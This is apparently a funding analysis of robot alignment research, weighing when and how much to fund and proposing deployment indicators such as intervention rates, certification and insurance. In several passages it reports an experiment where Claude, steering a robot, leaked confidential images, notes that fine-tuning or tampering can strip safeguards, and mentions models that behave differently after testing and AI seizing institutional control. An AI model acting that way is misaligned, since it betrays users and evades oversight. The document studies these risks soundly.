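With the steepest decline, the funders' disagreement about dates matters more than a twofold disagreement about stakes. It cannot matter more than a disagreement about stakes of over 2.5 times, because the funders' probabilities for 2030 are 50% and 20%, so even work that is useless after 2030 would be worth only 2.5 times as much by one funder's estimate as by the other's. If the probabilities were 50% and 5%, the limit would be ten times.

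Earlier deployment can lower the weight of slow projects. A method that takes seven years to reach products will miss most robots sold around 2030. If its usefulness is 0.2 for 2030, 1 for 2035 and 0.6 for 2040, its weight is 0.68 under the later deployment dates and 0.52 under the earlier ones. If robots are expected sooner, funding should therefore shift towards quick measures, such as staged software updates, and away from research that can no longer arrive in time.

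The share for robots also depends on how the same news affects other areas. If robots are coming sooner because AI in general is improving faster, software risks are coming sooner too. If the weights on those risks also rose by a third, the share for robots would not change, though the funder might spend the whole budget faster.

The rule has a flaw at very small sums because a logarithm makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, so every area gets something, however unimportant it is. But a real project needs at least a researcher and a robot, so a share too small to pay for both would achieve little. A funder should also subtract what others already spend, although they seem to spend little on robot alignment.

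### Reasons to fund the work now

An ISO committee is still drafting the standard for walking robots in workplaces, which could be published in about 2028. Sending researchers to its meetings costs little, but changing the standard after publication means waiting for the next revision. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought only 60% as much influence over AI developers in 2022 as in 2015, and that influence would eventually cost 50 times as much as at the start. Their guesses concern influence over developers rather than standards, but they reflect a real tendency for rules to become harder to change as an industry grows.

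This argument supports only some kinds of alignment work. The committee could require a log of software versions and of who was in control, because engineers already know how to keep one. It cannot require a test for hidden goals in a robot's model until someone invents one. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't mean the test will be ready for the 2028 edition.

Training people takes time that money cannot fully replace. According to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the best-placed researchers would combine skills in robotics, foundation-model alignment and safety engineering, and few laboratories have all three. The work typically also needs a robot, simulation software and computing power. The institute plans 12-week fellowships, two workshops a year and, in 2027, an online course. It describes a fellowship that trains thirty researchers a year, but it has not yet run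 the first cohort. Coefficient Giving likewise values money received today more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations in general need calendar time to hire and plan.

Neglect strengthens the case for funding robot alignment now, because the first projects in a field can work on the easiest problems. If returns are logarithmic and two areas have equal weights, raising annual spending from $1 million to $2 million in one does as much good as raising it from $100 million to $200 million in the other. Robot alignment may well have a much lower weight than a better-funded area, but the gap in spending is even larger, unless universities turn out to be doing substantial work on robot alignment without labelling it as such.

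Some decisions about robot design may also become hard to reverse. Developers run the best language models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Robot manufacturers have good reasons to run the model on board, since a lost connection could leave a robot stuck mid-task. The Physical AI Safety Institute warns that owners or intruders could then alter the model more easily, for example by training away its safeguards. Research on safeguards that survive such changes would be most useful before manufacturers settle on a design.

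### Reasons to wait

Robot models are changing quickly. One popular method uses rare words in a language model's vocabulary as codes for movements. Other developers attach a separate network that produces the movements, or use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a sequence of actions. A tool that explains the inner workings of one design may not work on the next. This is the problem Ord calls nearsightedness, here on a scale of years, and it weakens the case for detailed work on any single model.

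Companies will also fix many faults without a grant. The institute excludes ordinary failures from its agenda because customers will not buy a robot that often drops things or bumps into people. Companies face less commercial pressure to prevent rare harms, harm to people other than the buyer, and harm from a model that does well in every test but behaves differently later. Schmidt Sciences says that AI companies in general have less incentive to pay for basic safety research than for better products. A funder who leaves ordinary reliability to manufacturers therefore avoids paying for work that would happen anyway.

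Language-model alignment may transfer to robots, which is a stronger reason to wait. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, so better training methods for that model could improve the robot. Before the institute launched, its team found that concepts from the original model survive training on robot data and help produce the robot's behaviour. If safeguards survive too, the $1.85 billion already pays for much of what robots need.

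But some evidence suggests that safeguards transfer badly. The institute describes an experiment by Sharrock and colleagues in which Anthropic's model Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and passed the picture to the user. The institute says the same model refuses to reveal secrets in text. Its white paper also cites Qi and colleagues, who found that further training can weaken a language model's safeguards even when nobody intends it. Turning a language model into a VLA requires such training.

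The institute argues that robots need their own research because language-model methods may not transfer, and that the research is tractable because many techniques can be adapted from language models and older robotics. Its case depends on both claims, which can both be true if the ideas transfer but the finished safeguards do not. That is plausible, but it suggests that adapting existing methods might cost far less than inventing new ones.

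A fairly cheap experiment could help show whether robots need separate alignment research. Researchers would measure how often a vision-language model refuses dangerous household requests, train it on robot data, and repeat the test with the same requests. If refusals survived in several model designs, a funder could rely more on language-model research. The case for separate work would be much stronger if they disappeared. In Ord's terms, running this experiment is a way of choosing a direction, which is worth most when done early.

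Work on software risks draws on the same money as work on robots and may be more urgent. An AI system could gain control of institutions through persuasion and computer access while robots are still clumsy, so that work cannot wait until robots improve. Coefficient Giving cites shorter expected timelines to transformative AI as a reason for its rapid growth, and says the main limit on its impact is staff time rather than money. A new robot programme would therefore take up grantmakers' time as well as funds, and a complicated $5 million programme could displace a simple $50 million grant.

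Later AI systems might do the research that funders pay for now. The institute expects capable robots to arrive before AI can advance robotics research on its own, but it offers no evidence for that order. If the institute is wrong, some of the research funded now will look slow and expensive in hindsight.

### Waiting, a small programme or a large one

We can compare the three policies with a simple illustrative model. In the model, a new field can absorb $10 million in its first year, and spending can at most double each year, up to $100 million, because people need training. Research loses 11% of its value each year. Robots spread at the start of either 2032 or 2040, and clear signs of this appear three years earlier.

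- **Wait:** the funder spends nothing until the signs appear, then expands as fast as possible.
- **Small continuing programme:** the funder spends $10 million a year from 2027 and expands when the signs appear.
- **Large programme now:** the funder expands as fast as possible from 2027.

| Policy | Spent before 2032 | Still useful in 2032 | Spent before 2040 | Still useful in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
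| Wait | $70 million | $58 million | $70 million | $58 million |
| Small programme | $160 million | $129 million | $240 million | $156 million |
| Large programme | $250 million | $199 million | $1,050 million | $569 million |

Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of useful work is worth the same. Moving from waiting to the small programme costs about $80 million per doubling if robots spread in 2032 and about $120 million if they spread in 2040. Moving from the small programme to the large one costs about $145 million per doubling in the 2032 case and about $435 million in the 2040 case. The small programme is better value in both cases, and the large one is especially expensive if deployment is late because much of its research will be out of date by then.

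Waiting works only if funders notice the warning signs before robots spread. If they don't, waiting leaves no useful work, while the small programme would still leave about $36 million worth in 2032 or $63 million in 2040, along with trained people who could expand it. The programme would therefore insure against bad forecasts, at a yearly cost of about 0.5% of what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

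A large programme would be justified if a funder considered the stakes very high and early deployment likely, and if the projects could produce results soon enough to matter. It would also need many more qualified applicants than the field seems to have. At present, a funder with $100 million for robot alignment would probably have to fund weak projects or draw researchers away from software risks.

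The estimate of $10 million a year is much less secure than the preference for a small programme. When the stakes were assumed to be one-fifth as high, the allocation rule gave only $3 million out of $1 billion, which might pay for a fellowship and the experiment on refusals but little else. Someone who thinks language-model safeguards will transfer almost completely to robots could reasonably spend no more than that.

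Existing funding channels could support a programme of this size. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risk, so work on faults shared across a fleet or on AI systems' dependence on people might qualify. Work on falls and trapped fingers would not, and robot makers, insurers and workplace regulators have more reason to fund it.

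## Which indicators would show that wide deployment is near

A small research programme works as insurance only if the funder can tell when to expand it. The best indicators change before robots become common, and would probably not change if robots were to stay rare. Suppose wide deployment means a million AI-controlled robots doing paid work by the end of 2030, and a funder gives this a 20% chance (both figures are illustrative).

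### How far new evidence should move the estimate

To update the estimate, the funder converts it to odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if wide deployment is coming ÷ chance of it otherwise)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. If the evidence is twice as likely when wide deployment is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

Suppose that 20 of 100 possible futures have wide deployment, and that a large repeat order for warehouse robots appears by 2028 in 60% of those 20 and in 30% of the other 80. The order then appears in 12 + 24 = 36 futures, 12 of which have wide deployment, so seeing it raises the chance of wide deployment from 20% to a third. If no order appears, the chance falls to 12.5%, because only 8 of the remaining 64 futures have wide deployment. The absence of an order is therefore evidence against wide deployment, as long as the buyer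 would have announced one.

### Why the best-known figures are weak signals

Total shipments can grow strongly even if robots stay unproductive, because laboratories, data collectors and event organisers buy most of them. Suppose strong sales are 90% likely if wide deployment is coming and 75% likely otherwise (illustrative figures). Seeing strong sales would then raise a 20% estimated chance of wide deployment to only 23%.

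Funding rounds measure what investors expect. Agility announced plans to go public at a valuation of $2.5 billion while its robots at a car-parts factory worked inside a Plexiglas cage, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. That is about 1,400 times the company's 2025 sales, which Sankar puts at $1.8 million. Some of the money also follows government policy. MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes Chinese national policies and funds that promote robotics and support start-ups. Investment can still bring deployment closer, because it pays for training data and factories.

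A demonstration video shows a task that the company chose, at a place it prepared. In May 2026 Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages for eight hours, up from one hour in an earlier run, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). A long live broadcast is better evidence than an edited clip because viewers can see some of the failures. But viewers can learn little from eight hours at one conveyor about how the robots would do a different job, or what condition they would be in after a year.

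Announced factory capacity is an upper limit on output. UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the company says the plant will be able to make over 10,000 walking and wheeled robots a year. That is twice the 5,000 industrial Walker S robots that UBTECH expects to ship in 2026. Counterpoint Research says UBTECH raised that target from between 2,000 and 3,000.

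### Measures of useful work

AgiBot has proposed a measure of its own, called Worken. AGIBOT (2026) defines it as

active robots × autonomous hours per robot × output compared with a reference worker

At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, 15 Kuavo humanoids made by Leju Robotics ran for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled over 60,000 parts with a success rate above 98%, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. The 1,000 hours must be the total for all the robots, because at their usual 35 to 40 seconds a part, 15 robots running for 1,000 hours each would have handled more than a million parts.

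Each robot therefore ran for about 67 hours in the year. A skilled worker takes about 15 seconds a part and could have handled all 60,000 in 250 hours. Worken gives the same result, 15 × 67 × 0.25, or about 250. The 15 robots did as much in a year as one person could do in just over six weeks. Readers could not work this out from the number of robots or the success rate.

Worken also has weaknesses. AgiBot can choose a slow reference worker, and the measure omits cost and the time people spend helping the robot. Yesky's *智元创新日发布Worken，具身智能开始从“能干活”走向“算产出* (2026) notes that Worken is still AgiBot's own framework and needs more testing before it could become an industry standard.

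Companies usually publish a robot's success rate rather than its **intervention rate**, which is how often people have to step in. In a trial at a Siemens factory in Germany, a wheeled humanoid moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. That allows up to six failures an hour, though the robot may have corrected some of them itself. Xiaomi claims that its robot's success rate at feeding nuts to a car production line rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, against about 99% for people, according to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026). At one cycle every 76 seconds, 98% means about eight failures in an eight-hour shift. The failure rate fell almost fivefold in four months, and another drop of that size would be more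 informative than the 98% itself. Xiaomi has not disclosed the robot's intervention rate or how often it needed servicing.

One indicator is how many robots one person can supervise. If each robot needs i interventions an hour and each intervention takes h hours, the maximum is 1 ÷ (i × h). 1X's household robot NEO is 60% to 70% autonomous and relies on remote operators for the rest, according to Mondaq. If those percentages refer to working time, one operator can serve about three robots at most, and fewer when requests overlap.

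One indicator is the cost of getting a robot to do an hour's worth of human work. AgiBot's rental platform, Sharebot, charges from 3,500 yuan (about $517) a day, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*. That is about $65 an hour over an eight-hour day. At 40% of human speed, roughly the speed of the Kuavo robots, an hour's worth of human work costs about $160. Customers who rent a robot for a show may pay that, but a warehouse would not.

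Repeat orders are good evidence that wide deployment is near only if the buyers wanted the robots' labour. IT Home reports repeat orders at Booster Robotics, but the company's main customers are developers, schools and robot competitions. The same article reports that Galbot's robots have moved from a trial to daily operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. A larger order from those pharmacies would be better evidence than Booster's repeat orders.

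**Success on unseen tasks.** Developers use the word "unseen" loosely. In *WLA³* (2026), a new model succeeded in 81.9% of trials under "unseen" conditions, but its developers had trained it on the same six tasks and changed only the objects' positions, the lighting and the background. On the simulated benchmark in *X2Real* (2026), all four models did worse under changed conditions, and one completed only 4.85% of tasks even under familiar conditions. The benchmark's creators included their own model in the test, so it was not fully independent.

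*EBench* (2026) is a stricter test, which requires a single model to attempt 26 simulated tasks in 510 runs, with scenes, objects and instructions that do not appear in the training data. But the test set is public, so a developer could train on it. Tests on real robots provide better evidence but cost more. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which a neural network uses the first camera image and a robot's commands to predict what will happen. For six general-purpose models, each tested in the same 90 sessions, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983, though with so few models the true correlation could be as low as about 0.85. Developers could also learn to exploit the predictor's errors, so funders should still ask for some tests on real robots by outsiders.

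**Hand lifetime.** AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, has made over 15,000 robot hands, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), but customers need to know how long the hands last. Brandt argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that each added joint creates more possible faults. He is a senior executive at Universal Robots, which sells simpler robot arms, but the arithmetic supports him. If a hand has 20 joints that fail independently, and each lasts 20,000 hours on average (illustrative figures), the first failure comes after 1,000 hours on average, or about six months of single shifts.

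### Certification, insurance and shared software

ISO's standard for robots that must balance is due around May 2028, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a weakness in the first edition could last until 2033.

Fixed arms are further ahead than humanoids. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an outside laboratory had certified its high-speed arm to work without a fence. The arm slows down when something comes close, which a walking robot cannot always do safely. Humanoid makers are trying to lower the robot before it can fall. Neura's 80-kilogram humanoid collapses onto itself if it cannot recover its balance, Mint reports. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's new robot drops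 to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A robot that kneels whenever someone approaches might earn a certificate but would get little done in a busy aisle, so the conditions attached to a certificate matter as much as the certificate itself.

The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine already sells insurance for AI-controlled robots, and PYMNTS reports that it charges about 20% more than for conventional industrial equipment. The policy excludes damage from cyber attacks, according to Segye Ilbo's *日서 ‘피지컬 AI 로봇 전용 보험’ 나온다…수리비·배상금 보장*. The existence of a policy is weak evidence that wide deployment is near, because insurers want to enter new markets early. A price cut after several years of claims would be much stronger evidence. In car insurance, the American insurer Lemonade charges about 50% less per mile when Tesla's driving software is on, and it based this discount partly on its own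 claims data.

Nobody has published the size of the largest robot fleet that runs on one AI model. Global Times reports that AgiBot had produced a total of 20,000 robots by September 2026, so its largest such fleet could not have exceeded that number. Robots from different companies can also share a model or component. MERICS finds, for example, that China's humanoid makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software.

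### Ten indicators and proposed funding levels

Every level in the last column is a judgement. "More" means starting to double the small programme of about $10 million a year outlined earlier, and "less" means cutting it towards $3 million. The "less" levels apply at the end of 2028.

| Indicator | Latest value | Source | Updated | How easily gamed | Proposed level (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
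| Share of shipments going to productive deployment | 18% to factories and warehouses, 37% with service and guidance | Counterpoint Research | Once or twice a year | Fairly easily, by widening the categories | More: factories and warehouses above 40% for a year. Less: still below 20% |
| Repeat orders without subsidy | GXO's second order for Digit | Koetsier | Irregularly | Fairly easily, through related buyers | More: five unrelated customers each reorder 100 robots. Less: none has |
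| Intervention rate | Not published; about one failure an hour at Xiaomi | Chip.pl | Irregularly | Easily, by leaving out remote help | More: below one a shift at five customers. Less: still one an hour |
| Robots per human supervisor | About 3 at most, for NEO | Mondaq | Irregularly | Easily, by hiding remote staff | More: above 20. Less: below 5 |
| Cost per useful hour | From $65, before speed and help, for a rental | PYMNTS | Irregularly | Easily, by assuming a long life and full use | More: below $20 with help included. Less: above $30 |
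| Success on unseen tasks in independent tests | None found for homes; 56% in Figure's own test | Market Business News | Irregularly | With difficulty, if testers keep the tasks secret | More: above 80% of whole chores. Less: below 50% |
| Hand lifetime | Under a year in volume use | Roland Berger | Irregularly | Fairly easily, with light loads | More: 10,000 hours of real work. Less: below 2,000 |
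| Certification for work beside people | Standard for walking robots due around May 2028 | ZDNet Korea | At each drafting stage | With difficulty, though conditions can be narrow | More: two makers certified. Less: publication delayed beyond 2030 |
| Insurance terms | About 20% above conventional cover | PYMNTS | When insurers change terms | With difficulty, though insurers may underprice | More: no surcharge after two years of claims. Less: insurers stop covering injuries |
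| Largest fleet run on one model | Unknown; at most 20,000 for AgiBot | Global Times | Irregularly | Easily, by keeping software versions secret | More: 50,000. Less: below 20,000 |

A funder should not treat the ten indicators as independent. A lower intervention rate lets one person supervise more robots and makes each hour of work cheaper, so one better AI model could move all three indicators. Suppose each of the three is twice as likely to appear if wide deployment is near as if it is not. Counting them separately multiplies the odds by eight and raises a 20% chance to 67%. If the second and third follow entirely from the first, the chance rises only to 33%. If the second and third each add enough information to multiply the odds by a further 1.2, it rises to 42%. News reports can also share a source. City News Service, Global Times and Yesky all report AgiBot's 43% market share, but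 the figure comes from a single count by Counterpoint.

A reasonable rule would be to expand the programme when two indicators with different causes, such as repeat orders and certification, both cross their thresholds. The funder should write down the thresholds in advance, because it is easy to explain away a result after seeing it. Expanding on a false alarm would cost about $10 million in the first year.

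### Which indicators come before which risks

Certification should come before most workplace injuries, because it lets employers remove the cages that separate robots from staff. If the standard appears in 2028 and product design takes another year, certified walking robots could be working beside people by about 2029. That is enough warning for better barriers or staged software updates, but far too little for research with a seven-year lead time. Homes need a different indicator because the standard excludes them. In October 2026, Tokio Marine's international arm and a British broker launched a policy for household humanoids that pays for injuries to visitors and up to £5,000 for some sudden damage in the home. The two companies expect the robots to begin reaching more British homes in 2027, according to Blu Radio's *Lanzan seguro para robots domésticos que cubre daños en casa*.

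The main indicator for shared faults is the size of the largest fleet on one model, even if no robot has yet hurt anyone. The proposed level of 50,000 robots is half the earlier exposure threshold of 100,000. A fleet growing 91% a year would double in about 13 months, so a funder who waited for an annual report could miss most of the warning period.

Purchases by armed forces and security agencies come before some kinds of misuse. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder* (2026) reports that Foundation, an American company, is believed to have shown the US Department of Homeland Security a humanoid that can navigate by itself and detect people, and to have proposed robots for border patrol. A demonstration is only a sales pitch, but a signed contract would justify work on controls for such robots, and an order for armed robots would make that work urgent.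 Secret purchases would give no public warning, nor would a criminal hacking a single robot.

If AI systems were ceasing to depend on people, the first signs would appear in the upkeep of power stations, mines and chip factories. Global Times, citing the robot's maker, reports that the Tien Kung humanoid already inspects electrical cabinets at sites in several Chinese provinces. The number of such sites that could run for months with nobody present would be a better indicator. Specialised machines count too, such as the wall-climbing robots that their maker says inspect a large storage tank in four days instead of at least 15.

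### The most important figures that nobody publishes

The most valuable missing figure is the number of human interventions per robot-hour, including remote help, for each site and task. It largely determines how much the work costs and how many supervisors it needs. Customers such as GXO, BMW and Longcheer could publish this figure, and they have less incentive than the robots' makers to make the robots look good. AgiBot needs the number of active robots, their autonomous hours and their relative output to calculate Worken, so it could publish those three figures separately and let others check the result.

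Makers told Mint that they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but they do not publish the operating hours needed to calculate an injury rate. Insurers could help most by publishing claim rates. PYMNTS reports that more than 1,000 Sharebot robots were insured by April 2026, so their insurer could publish claims per thousand robot-days without naming any customer. Workplace regulators could also require the fuller accident reports described earlier.

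Only robot makers and AI suppliers know how many machines run each version of a model. Governments could require them to report any version that runs on more than 10,000 robots (a proposed threshold). Nvidia could report how many robots use its GR00T models, if it knows.

Listed companies, including Unitree and UBTECH, could report first orders and repeat orders separately and say how much revenue came from public bodies or their own shareholders. The International Federation of Robotics already surveys suppliers and could ask unlisted companies for the same information.

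Makers of robot hands could use their spare-part sales to estimate and publish how long the hands last. In a hypothetical example, if 10,000 hands each work 2,000 hours in a year and owners replace 2,000 of them because of wear, hands last about 10,000 working hours on average. AgiLink could do this calculation if it tracks which of the hands it sells are replacements and how many hours its customers' robots work.
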